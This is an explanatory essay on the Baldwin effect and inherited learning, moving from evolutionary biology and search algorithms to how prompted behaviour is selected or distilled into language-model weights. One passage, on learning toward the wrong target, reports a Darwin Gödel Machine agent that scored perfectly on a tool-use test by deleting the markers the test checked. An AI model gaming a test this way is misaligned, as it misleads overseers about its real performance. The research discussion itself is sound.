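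This example applies learning rules from *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure* (Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff, 2006) to invented numbers. Without learning, two equally common genotypes, A and B, have fitnesses of 1 and 4.

| What learning adds to fitness | Fitness of A | Fitness of B | B's share of offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 1 for everyone | 2 | 5 | 71% |
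| The square root of inborn fitness | 2 | 6 | 75% |
| The square of inborn fitness | 2 | 20 | 91% |

Only the last rule speeds up evolution. Under the square-root rule, B gains twice as much from learning as A does, yet selection for B weakens because A's fitness doubles while B's rises by only 50%. Learning speeds up evolution only when it raises fitness by a larger proportion in those born fitter.

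The condition also fits both stages of Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. At first, learning creates fitness differences between partly correct genotypes, which would otherwise all do equally badly. At the last switch, learning shrinks the fitness difference. An organism that has this switch wrong and cannot learn has a fitness of 1, compared with 20 for the perfect organism, while one that can learn the setting does almost as well as the perfect organism.

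The proof covers only populations on a single slope where the gain function keeps rising or keeps falling. Paenke and colleagues also simulated a case where the function rises and then falls. The learning population moved ahead at first, then began to lose its lead at about the predicted point. The condition can't be used to predict how long a population needs to cross a valley between two peaks, because that depends on rare events rather than average movement.

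### Fruit flies that learned which fruit to avoid

Mery and Kawecki found both effects in living animals in 2004. They let fruit flies lay eggs on pineapple or orange and, in one set of lines, bred only from the eggs on pineapple. In some of these lines, they first added a bitter chemical to the orange so that the flies could learn to prefer pineapple, then put out fresh orange before collecting the eggs for breeding. In other lines, they bred from eggs on orange and made the pineapple bitter. After 23 generations, they measured the flies' preferences without any bitter chemical.

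| Fruit the flies were bred to prefer | Inborn preference at the start | After selection without learning | After selection with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pineapple | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Orange | 58% | 72% | 66% |

In flies, learning sped up the evolution of a preference for pineapple and slowed that of a preference for orange. This is more direct evidence for Baldwin's idea than Waddington's wing-vein experiment, because the flies learned and their inborn behavior changed.

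Paenke and colleagues suggest that the flies' initial preference explains the difference. A fly that strongly prefers the wrong fruit rarely tries the right one, so it has little chance to learn, while a fly that already prefers the right fruit has little left to learn. If learning helps most in between, the gain function rises for flies starting below the middle, as with pineapple, and falls for those starting above it, as with orange. A simulation with such a gain function reproduced the pattern, but the researchers had chosen the function's shape to fit the experiment, so the result shows only that the explanation is possible. They acknowledge that there may be other explanations.

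### Which parts of a behavior become inborn

Most behaviors have several parts, and learning may hide some of them from selection more than others. Morgan, Suchow and Griffiths (2020), in *What the Baldwin Effect affects depends on the nature of plasticity*, simulated organisms with ten traits, each controlled by one gene. A "fixed" version of the gene guarantees the trait, and a "plastic" version gives the organism some probability of learning it. Learning doesn't directly reduce fitness, but it can fail.

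If a trait adds the same amount of fitness whenever an organism has it, the fixed gene is worth that amount times the chance that learning fails. The gene therefore adds 90% of the trait's value when organisms learn the trait 10% of the time, but only 10% when they learn it 90% of the time. So in the simulations, selection made traits that were hard to learn inborn more often than traits that were easy to learn. It also favored fixed genes for traits that contributed more to fitness and for traits that other traits depended on.

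Learning from others can reverse the process. In another version, an organism was more likely to learn a trait if more of the previous generation had it. The outcome depended mostly on how easy a trait was to learn once it was common. The fixed genes settled at about 10% if everyone could then learn it, close to the level that mutation alone would produce, and at about 90% if nobody could. In some runs, a trait was hard to learn until most of the population had it. Fixed genes spread first and made the trait common. It then became easy to learn from others, so the fixed genes lost most of their advantage and declined.

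Morgan and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 2,400 people took the place of the simulated learners, in 40 generations of 60. Each person was shown for 15 seconds which of eight cartoon amoebas were good and which were bad, then sorted them from memory. Each person also had eight simulated genes, one per amoeba, without knowing it. If a gene was fixed, its amoeba counted as correctly sorted whatever the person answered, and people with higher scores passed on more of their genes. When the rule was simple, such as "blue amoebas are good", fixed genes became no more common than mutation alone would make them. They spread most when the rule had an exception, especially for the amoebas that were exceptions. Because the genes were simulated, the experiment tests how human learning would steer selection, not whether it has done so.

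### Escaping a trap by leaving the genes unchanged

In these examples, the hiding effect slows evolution by weakening selection in a useful direction. If selection is pulling a population in the wrong direction, the same weakening should help. *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (Benito, Lutzeyer and Doerr, 2026) proves that it can help for three simple search algorithms.

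All three algorithms look for the best string of n bits. In each iteration they copy the current string and flip each bit of the copy with probability 1/n. The copy replaces the current string if it scores at least as well. The algorithms differ in how they use local search, which here means repeatedly making the single flip that raises the score most, until no flip raises it further:

- The Darwinian algorithm does not use local search and scores the copy as it is.
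- The Lamarckian algorithm replaces the copy with its improved version and scores that.
- The Baldwinian algorithm gives the copy the score of its improved version but leaves the copy itself unchanged.

The researchers tested them on a problem designed to mislead. The string is divided into blocks of k bits, and the best string has only 1s. Counting from the left, each block of all 1s earns k points until the first block that contains a 0. That block earns more points the fewer 1s it has, and the blocks after it earn nothing. With k = 4, it earns 3 points for 0000, 2 for 0001, 1 for 0011 and none for 0111, but completing it earns 4. A string whose first incomplete block is 0000 is at a *local optimum*, because flipping any bit in that block lowers the score even though a better string exists.

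The Darwinian algorithm can leave 0000 only by flipping all four bits in the same iteration without flipping any earlier bits in the string. For blocks of length k, this takes on the order of n^k iterations. The search gets stuck this way at a number of blocks proportional to n, so the total is on the order of n^(k+1) iterations.

The Lamarckian algorithm needs to flip only three of the four bits, because local search then completes the block. That removes one factor of n, leaving n^k. But if it flips only one or two bits, local search turns them back to 0 and the algorithm keeps the result, so it has to start again from 0000.

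The Baldwinian algorithm keeps those flips. Local search from 0001 or 0011 leads back to 0000, so all of these strings get the same score and the algorithm can drift among them. Eventually it drifts to three 1s. Local search can now complete the block, so the score jumps, and from then on the algorithm rejects any string from which local search cannot complete the block. In effect, the local optimum becomes part of a plateau that the algorithm can leave. A useful flip takes on the order of n iterations. The number of flips needed depends on k but not on n, so the total for all blocks is on the order of n² iterations.

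### Counting the cost of local search

An iteration with local search takes more computation than one without, so Benito and colleagues also counted how many times each algorithm scores a string. They pessimistically assumed that every local search step scores all n neighboring strings.

A Darwinian iteration scores one string. A Lamarckian iteration scores on the order of n strings, because it starts from a string that local search has already improved and needs only a few more steps on average. The Baldwinian algorithm never saves its repairs, so many of its earlier blocks are still one bit short of complete, and local search has to complete them again in each iteration. That takes on the order of n steps and n² scored strings per iteration, or n⁴ scored strings over n² iterations.

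| | Iterations | Strings scored | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | n^(k+1) | n^(k+1) | n³ | n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁶ |
| Lamarckian | n^k | n^(k+1) | n³ | n⁴ | n⁵ | n⁶ |
| Baldwinian | n² | n⁴ | n⁴ | n⁴ | n⁴ | n⁴ |

Baldwinian search is slowest for blocks of two, ties for blocks of three, where k + 1 equals 4, and is fastest for blocks of four or more. If local search added almost nothing to the Lamarckian algorithm's total, that total could fall to n^k. Baldwinian search, with its own local search counted in full, would then tie at k = 4 and be faster from k = 5. These formulas leave out constant factors and describe long strings with a fixed block length, so they can't be used to tell which algorithm is faster on a particular short string.

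The researchers also compared larger versions of the algorithms, with populations of strings, on two standard problems about graphs (networks of points joined by lines). In *maximum independent set*, the goal is to find the largest set of points with no two joined. In *maximum cut*, the goal is to divide the points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. They used six datasets, each with 7,500 test graphs, and gave each run a budget of 40,000 evaluations. The table gives average scores on some of the datasets, which are named after the random process that generated the graphs.

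| Problem and dataset | Darwinian | Lamarckian | Baldwinian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set, Erdős–Rényi large | 30.7 | 37.8 | 42.1 |
| Independent set, Barabási–Albert large | 405.7 | 429.0 | 433.6 |
| Independent set, RB large | 31.2 | 37.1 | 36.9 |
| Maximum cut, Erdős–Rényi large | 23,549 | 23,862 | 23,857 |
| Maximum cut, RB large | 31,623 | 32,001 | 32,001 |

Darwinian search came last on every dataset. On independent sets, Baldwinian search beat Lamarckian search on five of the six datasets, and Lamarckian search was slightly ahead on the sixth, the large RB graphs. On maximum cut, the two were practically tied on all six. A mixed algorithm, which saved the improved version only some of the time, did not consistently beat both.

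Two details of the setup favor the Baldwinian results on independent sets. First, the budget counted each string once and left out the work of local search, though on the large RB graphs Baldwinian search took about 20 seconds per run and Lamarckian search took 3.4. Second, local search on this problem only removed points that broke the rule. Lamarckian search makes those removals permanent, so it may lose points that a later solution could have used. On maximum cut, where local search improved the solution, saving the improvement did no harm.

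Hinton and Nowlan pointed out that improvements can be difficult to write back into the genotype. This difficulty doesn't arise on these problems, because local search changes the string itself, but it does in evolutionary robotics, where the genotype is a set of instructions for building a robot. Baldwinian search avoids the difficulty by changing only the genotype's score.

### Inherited learning and the wrong target

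Copying what was learned can save a great deal of time on a problem without traps. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate how much time it saves in a model where individuals choose between two actions. In each generation only one action succeeds, and everyone who chose the other leaves no offspring. A family line grows fastest if the share of its members choosing each action equals that action's chance of success.

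In Lo and Zhao's main example, the chance that the first action succeeds changes permanently from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a line with the new best behavior, and the rest follow the old one. With selection alone, the population takes an average of 145 generations to eliminate 99% of the growth loss caused by the old behavior. Most of that time passes before the rare line becomes common. Lo and Zhao call this delay the *seed penalty*, and their formula adds about 28 generations to it for each tenfold decrease in the line's starting share of the population.

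If individuals instead learn a tenth of the remaining difference in each generation and pass on what they learned, the population needs only 22 generations. The lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the difference, so the difference has to shrink to a tenth of its original size, and 0.9^22 is about 0.1. The population no longer has to wait for the rare line and could adapt without it. When individuals also try one random improvement per generation before learning, the time falls to 6.2 generations.

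Inherited learning speeds up adaptation in the long run only if it is fast enough. In this example, if individuals learned less than about 7.8% of the difference per generation, the last stage of adaptation would be slower than under selection alone. This is because learning makes the two lines more alike, which weakens selection between them. This is the hiding effect again, even though the offspring here inherit what their parents learned.

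The model assumes that learning always moves behavior in the right direction. *Inherited Learning in an Artificial Ecology* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2026) tested how much the direction matters in simulated creatures that harvest food and divide on a grid. Creatures that inherited what their parents had learned filled the grid in all 20 runs. Creatures that instead inherited random changes of the same total size filled it in two runs or none, depending on the method. But some of that random change affected situations the creatures could never meet. When the researchers randomized only the preferences within each situation, the creatures filled the grid in 18 of 20 runs, though they took about three times as long on average as those that inherited real learning. The benefit in this case was mostly speed, and the first comparison alone would have greatly exaggerated it.

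Speed is harmful if the target is wrong. Lo and Zhao also consider learning and search that aim at a behavior an evaluator mistakenly rates as best. Progress by the evaluator's measure is as fast as before, and trying more variants makes it faster still. But the behavior settles on the wrong target, and the lineage's growth stays permanently lower because of the error. They cite a real example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. One agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on.

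In the model, the population can still recover, because selection acts on actual offspring and not on the evaluator's ratings. But it recovers only if some line has kept the right behavior, and small errors take longest to correct. If the evaluator's target is 55% when the best value is 60%, the correct line's growth advantage over a line at the wrong target is about one sixteenth of its advantage over the old behavior. Starting from one individual in 10,000, the correct line would need roughly 1,800 generations to become common, while the line that learns from the evaluator gets close to the wrong target within a few dozen.

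## Selecting models that respond well to prompts, and copying what prompts produce

A behavior that first depended on a prompt can become part of a model through selection, as in Baldwin's proposal, or through direct copying, as in Lamarck's. Developers can use both on the same model. Telling them apart first requires deciding what counts as a genotype, a generation and an act of selection when the organism is a program.

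### What corresponds to what

| Biology | Language models | Where the pairing is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Genotype | Weights | Training changes a model's weights, but an animal keeps the same genes for life |
| Phenotype | Behavior under a given prompt | One set of weights can run under thousands of prompts at once |
| Learning within a lifetime | *In-context learning*, in which a model adapts by using information in its prompt | The adaptation disappears with the prompt |
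| Generation | A new model built from an earlier one | The new model may receive all, some or none of the earlier one's weights |
| Mutation | Changes to design, data or training method | Developers usually make these changes on purpose |
| Selection | Decisions about which models to keep, use and build on | The people deciding have goals, as a breeder does |

Training is the hardest part to place in the analogy with evolution. *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) compares training to evolution, because it changes the weights slowly, and compares in-context learning to plasticity. The paper compares only what the two processes achieve and does not claim that the mechanisms match. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) instead compares the training of one model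 to the development of one organism. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that training lies somewhere between human evolution and human learning.

Which comparison fits best depends on what the next model inherits. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) lists several ways a language model could reproduce. One is to copy the weight file, which passes on everything exactly. In another, the parent passes on only a short program that trains a new model, so the offspring has to learn its weights from scratch. In that case, the program is the genotype, and the trained weights are more like a grown body. If developers instead continue training the parent's weights, the weights are the genotype, and training changes what later models inherit.

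### Selection among finished models

A single training run uses gradient descent to adjust one model, so it has no population to select from. Dalla Riva therefore places selection at the level of finished models, which developers copy, fine-tune, use to teach successors, or abandon. This process is Darwinian if new models inherit substantial structure from their parents, if lineages differ in what they pass on, and if models that perform better as a whole are more likely to become parents. Dalla Riva thinks these conditions are more plausible in controlled populations of very small models than in the commercial market, where the tasks that decide success can change quickly.

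Dalla Riva also sees a Baldwin effect in how the two levels interact. In training, a model learns to predict the next word, while benchmarks and users influence which lineages continue. This interpretation holds if successors inherit a design and a training recipe but start from random weights. Models then survive partly because of what they learned, and their successors have to learn it again. If successors start from the trained weights, they inherit what was learned, and the process is at least partly Lamarckian.

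### Keeping starting weights that learn well

The clearest example of the Baldwin effect in modern neural networks comes from *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (2018), in which Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues evolved the starting weights of small networks. Each network trained briefly on a task, and its score during or after training determined whether it had offspring. The offspring inherited the parent's starting weights with small random changes, but nothing the parent had learned in training.

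In one task, a network had to reproduce a sine wave from ten points on it. The wave's height and horizontal position varied, so a network that didn't learn could at best produce the average curve. Each network took five training steps per wave, and the researchers then measured its error on ten new points. After 20,000 generations, the evolved network produced a sine wave before seeing any points, and the five steps only had to move and stretch it to fit. The shape shared by all the waves had become inborn, while the network still learned each wave's height and position.

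The researchers compared this with MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which looks for good starting weights by calculation. If θ stands for the starting weights and L for the error on a task, one training step of size α gives

θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ).

MAML changes θ to lower L(θ′), the error after the step. This requires calculating how a small change in the starting weights would alter the result of learning, which becomes impractical when learning takes many steps. Evolution needs only the final score. The two methods reached similar accuracy on the sine waves, although Fernando and colleagues found that MAML needs less data in simple cases. Evolution could also adjust things MAML could not easily handle, such as the set of twelve motor commands available to a simulated robot.

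The researchers used that robot, a two-dimensional cheetah, to compare three kinds of inheritance. Darwinian cheetahs did not learn. Baldwinian cheetahs learned during each 30-second episode but returned to their inherited weights before the next. Lamarckian cheetahs kept their learned weights from one episode to the next and passed them on. Each cheetah's fitness was its total reward over ten episodes, so learning slowly lowered its fitness.

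When the task was to run at a target speed, Lamarckian cheetahs did best and Darwinian ones worst. The target rose by a small step in each episode, so the weights from one episode were a good start for the next, which favored the Lamarckian method. When the cheetahs had to alternate between running forwards and backwards, Baldwinian cheetahs did best and Lamarckian ones worst, because the Lamarckian cheetahs learned only to run backwards. The second comparison rests on five evolutionary runs, two Baldwinian, two Lamarckian and one Darwinian. The Lamarckian cheetahs also differed both in what they inherited and in whether they started each episode afresh, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

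The Baldwinian lines kept learning. In the alternating task, their learning rate (the size of each training step) evolved to between 0.005 and 0.01, while in the Lamarckian lines it fell to 0.00001. Fernando and colleagues concluded that evolution had absorbed biases that sped up learning more than it had absorbed fixed behaviors. That could not have happened in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, where the target never changed and an organism could be born with the whole answer. If developers select language models for how well they perform under many different prompts, later models should likewise respond better to prompts, but not necessarily need them less.

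### How much of the work selection does

MAML also throws away what each network learned, yet it has no population and uses gradients instead of selection. Grimmer, in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, shows why this difference matters less than it seems. The derivation assumes asexual organisms whose genotype is a list of continuous numbers and whose population varies only a little. The average genotype φ then changes from one generation to the next by

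σ²∇log F(φ) + noise,

where F is fitness and σ² is the amount of genetic variation. This is gradient ascent on the logarithm of fitness, with the variation acting as the learning rate.

Grimmer then adds a simple risk to learning. Young birds must learn to identify predators, and each mistake carries the same chance of death. If that chance is 5%, a bird that makes 10 mistakes while learning has a 60% chance of surviving, and one that makes 40 has a 13% chance. Selection therefore favors birds that learn quickly, even if all of them end up equally skilled. The resulting measure of fitness matches the one used in MAML++, a later version of MAML that scores a network throughout its training instead of only at the end.

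Gradient updates are compatible with the Baldwin effect when they improve the starting weights' capacity to learn, but not when they train those weights to reproduce what an earlier learner produced.

A 2026 eLife preprint, *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, used much the same procedure as Fernando and colleagues but on one task at a time. The evolved networks balanced a pole no better than untrained ones. On a second task, learning the attributes of plants and animals, they also did poorly at first but then learned much faster. An unevolved network needed 1,597 passes through the data to reach a set standard, while one evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148. The 148 passes don't include the training done during those generations.

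The reviewers questioned how much of this was due to selection. One asked for a control in which a network trains briefly, receives random changes and repeats the cycle, with no selection. Another considered the method a rediscovery of a 2020 evolutionary version of MAML and of Fernando and colleagues' work, and noted that Hinton and Nowlan's organisms had already inherited their starting settings but not what they learned. This reviewer also suspected that the results depended heavily on settings such as the amount of training per generation, and tentatively suggested that evolution had pushed the network's internal representations of all the items apart, which would make any later sorting of them easier. In that case the networks inherited something that helped them learn, but little knowledge of the task. The preprint's results are consistent with Fernando and colleagues' conclusion, but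 without the control they are weak evidence for it.

### Choosing language models by what they can become

The evidence on this kind of selection in language models is indirect. Developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples and then use reinforcement learning. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that a model's score after fine-tuning can be a misleading guide to its score after reinforcement learning. The share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts was a better guide. Among models fine-tuned in different ways on one dataset, ranking by this measure almost matched ranking by final score, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement.

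*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared versions of one model saved at different points during fine-tuning. By around 2,000 steps, the model's score before reinforcement learning had improved only moderately, but its performance after reinforcement learning had risen sharply. Performance after reinforcement learning was highest for the version saved at about 3,000 steps.

Hinton and Nowlan's partly correct organisms had the same kind of hidden difference, in their chances of learning the answer. Stressing the score after reinforcement learning may therefore lead a developer to choose a different model than the current score would. This is a Baldwin effect only if the developer then builds the next generation from the chosen model's starting weights, rather than from the trained weights, which retain what the model learned.

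### Writing a prompted behavior back into weights

To copy what a prompt produces, developers record what a model writes under the prompt and train a model to write the same without it. Animals could hardly copy what they learn into their genes this way because, as Hinton and Nowlan pointed out, they would have to run development and learning in reverse. Turney expected the same obstacle in most serious computing problems. In Turney's work, the genotype was a set of biases for a program that built decision trees from data. Going from the biases to a tree was easy, but no one knew how to recover the biases from a tree.

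A neural network avoids this obstacle because training can reach the right weights through many small changes, each of which brings the output a little closer to the desired one.

Suppose a model asks a clarifying question 90% of the time with a prompt and 10% of the time without it. In the simplest case, a single number, the log-odds of asking, controls this behavior. If each training step raises that number by the gap between 0.9 and the current probability, the model without the prompt asks 20% of the time after one step, then 33%, 47% and 58%. A real model has billions of weights, and backpropagation calculates the direction of change for all of them at once.

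Theory also gives some reason to think that weights can hold what a prompt contributes. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves that for a block of a transformer, the usual design for language models, a certain small change to the weights has the same effect on the output as adding a context. But this result applies to a particular input, so it does not guarantee that one permanent change will reproduce the prompt's effect on every question.

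Training recovers weights from answers only approximately, because many different sets of weights fit the same recorded answers and may behave differently on other questions. When Hintze trained a small language model's offspring on text sampled from the parent, the offspring copied a short genome almost exactly but acquired only part of the parent's knowledge. This took billions of tokens and days of computing. Turney's obstacle also remains for everything outside the weights. A gradient can show how to change weights to get a certain answer, but in ordinary training it doesn't show which design or mix of data would have led to those weights.

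### The objection that this is Lamarck, not Baldwin

When developers copy a prompted behavior directly by training on prompted answers, the mechanism is not the Baldwin effect, because the training transfers what was learned.

Bateman's inbred flies never assimilated the missing vein because they had no genetic variation for selection to act on. Copying a prompted behavior doesn't require variation, so a developer with only one model can still train the behavior into its weights.

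Examining the finished models may not reveal how they got the behavior. Turney argued that Baldwinian and Lamarckian evolution have almost indistinguishable effects, so telling them apart requires looking at the mechanism. Biologists could not do this for animals until Weismann distinguished body cells from reproductive cells. A language model's training record can show which process produced the behavior, if the developer has kept and published the record.

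Selection still plays a part, and the objection goes too far if it denies this. Developers try many prompts, keep the ones that work and often discard bad answers before training. They can copy only behaviors that a model can produce when prompted, so the temporary change comes before the inherited one, as in Morgan's account. Developers also choose among the resulting models. The copying differs from Lamarckian inheritance as well, because developers can copy a behavior into an unrelated model, while animals in Lamarck's theory could pass habits only to their offspring.

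### Reinforcement learning on prompted attempts

Reinforcement learning combines selection with copying. In a simple version, if r is the reward for a prompted attempt and b is the average reward, the attempt changes the weights in proportion to

(r − b)∇log p(attempt).

The second part, ∇log p(attempt), is the change that ordinary training would make to copy the attempt, and it makes the model more likely to produce that attempt again. The first part scales this change. It is negative for attempts with below-average rewards, so those attempts become less likely.

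Selection here acts on attempts that all come from the same weights. It is closer to an animal keeping the actions that worked than to a population keeping its fittest members, so on Dalla Riva's account it is still part of development. But a good prompt can help much as learning helped Hinton and Nowlan's organisms. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has a 6% chance of containing a success to reinforce. A prompt that raises the success rate to 5% raises that chance to 96%.

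The predictions of the Baldwin effect hold to different degrees in the three cases:

| Prediction | Selecting models | Reinforcing prompted attempts | Copying prompted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change needs variation to select from | Yes, among models | Yes, among attempts | No |
| A behavior spreads only if it improves the score | Mostly, apart from chance and hitch-hiking | Mostly, apart from side effects of training | No, developers can copy any behavior |
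| Good learning can hide differences from selection | Yes, if a prompt makes all models do well | Yes, if a prompt makes all attempts succeed | No |
| The behavior becomes independent of the prompt only if needing the prompt is penalized | Yes | Often, if the prompt stays in place | No, training removes the prompt |
| Varied tasks favor readiness to learn over fixed behavior | Yes | Possibly, if the tasks vary within training | Only if the copied answers show learning |

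The hiding effect is especially simple in reinforcement learning. If every attempt succeeds, every reward equals the average, so r − b is zero and the weights do not change. A prompt that makes the task easy enough can therefore stop training, even though the model might still fail without the prompt. To get the model to succeed on its own, a developer then has to score it without the prompt or train it to copy its prompted successes.

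## Context distillation, which trains a model to act as if a prompt were present

Context distillation copies a prompted behavior into a model's weights. One copy of the model, the *teacher*, receives the prompt. Training adjusts the weights of a second copy, the *student*, until, without the prompt, it responds as the teacher does. The two copies usually start out identical, so any difference between their answers comes from the prompt.

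### Matching the teacher's probabilities

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Context distillation trains on these probabilities. In a typical version:

1. The developer gathers inputs that the prompt should affect, such as questions from users.
2. The teacher answers each input with the prompt in place.
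3. The student reads the same input and answer without the prompt, and a program compares the two models' probabilities at every token of the answer.
4. Training changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

A developer could also train the student on the teacher's text alone, but the text contains less information than the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher would write A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, the probabilities give both figures at once, while one recorded answer shows only A or only B, so the student needs many answers to learn the proportions. In *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024) add that matching probabilities leaves the student unchanged wherever the prompt makes no difference. Training on text pushes the student towards whichever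 token appears in the text, which can damage its existing knowledge.

The usual measure of the gap between the two models is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the same options, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

which is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. The order of P and Q matters. Suppose the next token must be A or B, and the teacher gives A a probability of 0.9 while the student gives it 0.5. Then

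D(teacher‖student) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

D(student‖teacher) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

The first, called *forward* KL, averages over what the teacher would write. It is large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher often writes, so minimizing it pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write. The second, *reverse* KL, averages over what the student would write. It is large if the student often writes something the teacher would avoid, so minimizing it pushes the student to stay within the teacher's likely answers, even if it leaves some of them out.

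The difference matters when a student cannot copy its teacher exactly. For example, the teacher might give answers A and B a probability of 49% each and C, a bad answer, 2%.

| Student | A | B | C | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its answers evenly | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Nearly always writes A | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL favors the first student, which gives the bad answer a third of the time, while reverse KL favors the second, which almost never gives one of the teacher's two good answers.

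### From the first assistant prompt to Prompt Baking

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the name "context distillation" in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), where they trained an assistant prompt of fourteen conversations into a model. They did not simply fine-tune the model on the prompt's text, because that makes a model more likely to write text like the prompt, and they wanted a model that wrote what should come after it. For example, a model whose prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list does not predict 64 at the start of a new text, although it continues the sequence if someone begins counting.

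They therefore trained the student to match the prompted model's predictions on a large body of ordinary text, using forward KL. In larger models, this training reduced toxic output about as much as the prompt did. People who compared the two in conversation preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that the student was slightly worse.

In *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), Snell, Klein and Zhong applied the method to instructions for ten language tasks, scoring answers by their overlap with reference answers. The model scored 9.0 without instructions and 43.4 with them. The student scored 34.7 without them, keeping about three quarters of the benefit while reading 11.1 times fewer tokens. In a related test, they added explanations of why certain answers were right or wrong. The student gained most on the tasks where the explanations had helped the teacher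 most, as one would expect, since the student learns by copying the teacher.

Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Baking*, made the procedure fast, often finishing in as little as five minutes. They froze the original weights and trained a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA), a small set of additional weights. The adapter adds the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, giving W + BA, so training sets far fewer numbers. Removing the adapter restores the original model.

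On six math, coding and general reasoning benchmarks, the baked models came within 1.4 percentage points of the accuracy achieved with worked examples in the prompt. With instruction prompts, they came within 8%. Accuracy on the other benchmarks fell by at most 3.4%. Stopping training early produced a weaker version of the behavior. For example, a model half-trained on an "always sad" prompt wrote moderately sad text instead of switching between neutral and very sad answers. A prompt tends to lose its influence over a long conversation, but the baked personas stayed almost constant.

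The researchers also tried updating the teacher throughout training, so that it was always the student's latest version with the prompt added. The student's behavior can then go beyond what the prompt originally produced. In preliminary tests on simple instructions, accuracy rose 15 to 40% above that of the original prompted model.

### Training on the student's own answers

In all these methods, the student trains on text it did not generate. In use, it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes, and it may never have seen how the teacher would recover from them. Even a student with only a 1% chance of straying at each token will stray at least once in 87% of 200-token answers. Kujanpää and colleagues partly addressed this by generating answers with extra randomness, so that some contained errors and the student could learn how the teacher would continue after them.

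Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, let the student write the answers. Training is *on-policy* if the model learns from its own current outputs and *off-policy* if it learns from text that came from elsewhere. In their method, the student answers an input x without the prompt c. The teacher then reads the prompt, the input and the student's answer y, and gives its probabilities for each token as if it had been writing. The student's weights θ change to reduce

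L(θ) = average over y of (1/|y|) Σₜ D(p_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_teacher(· | c, x, y_<t)),

where |y| is the answer's length and y_<t is the part of it before token t. This is reverse KL, averaged over the tokens of answers that the student itself wrote. If the student takes a wrong turn, the next terms of the sum show what a prompted model would do from there. To save computation, the researchers compared only the 256 tokens that the student considered most likely at each position.

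They tested two kinds of prompt. The first was lessons a model had written for itself. The model attempted 30 math problems without seeing the correct answers and noted general lessons from each attempt. It did the same for two simple grid games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, whose rules it partly had to work out. The second kind was *system prompts*, the standing instructions a developer puts before a user's messages. One was for medical multiple-choice questions, and the other was for a safety task, classifying posts from datasets that include hate speech. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the off-policy column shows the results for ordinary context distillation.

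| Task and model | No prompt | Prompt kept | Off-policy student | On-policy student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
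| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

On-policy training beat off-policy training in eight of the nine rows, but often by a small margin. The Sokoban test had 128 games, so the difference there is three games. The two methods differ both in which model generates the answers and in the direction of the KL divergence, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

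More surprisingly, every student beat the prompted model it was copying. Ye and colleagues point out that the students were trained on problems that the prompted model never had. On the math and game tasks, they also saved the student every two training steps and kept the version with the highest test score, which could only help the trained models. The table is good evidence that a student can do without the prompt, but it doesn't show as clearly that training a behavior into the weights works better than prompting for it.

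The on-policy students also forgot less. When the researchers trained the safety prompt into a smaller model on-policy, its accuracy on medical questions stayed about the same, roughly 4 points above the off-policy student's. Sokoban accuracy was 53.9% with a fixed teacher but 18.8% with one that changed along with the student, as in Bhargava and colleagues' moving target. Training with the changing teacher also sometimes broke down.

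For the math and game results in the table, the researchers generated 300 sets of lessons, selected the set that helped most on separate test problems, and trained on it. With randomly chosen lessons, on-policy accuracy on Frozen Lake was 26.5% instead of 38.3%. Selecting the lessons therefore added about 12 percentage points, which is more than the difference between on-policy and off-policy training.

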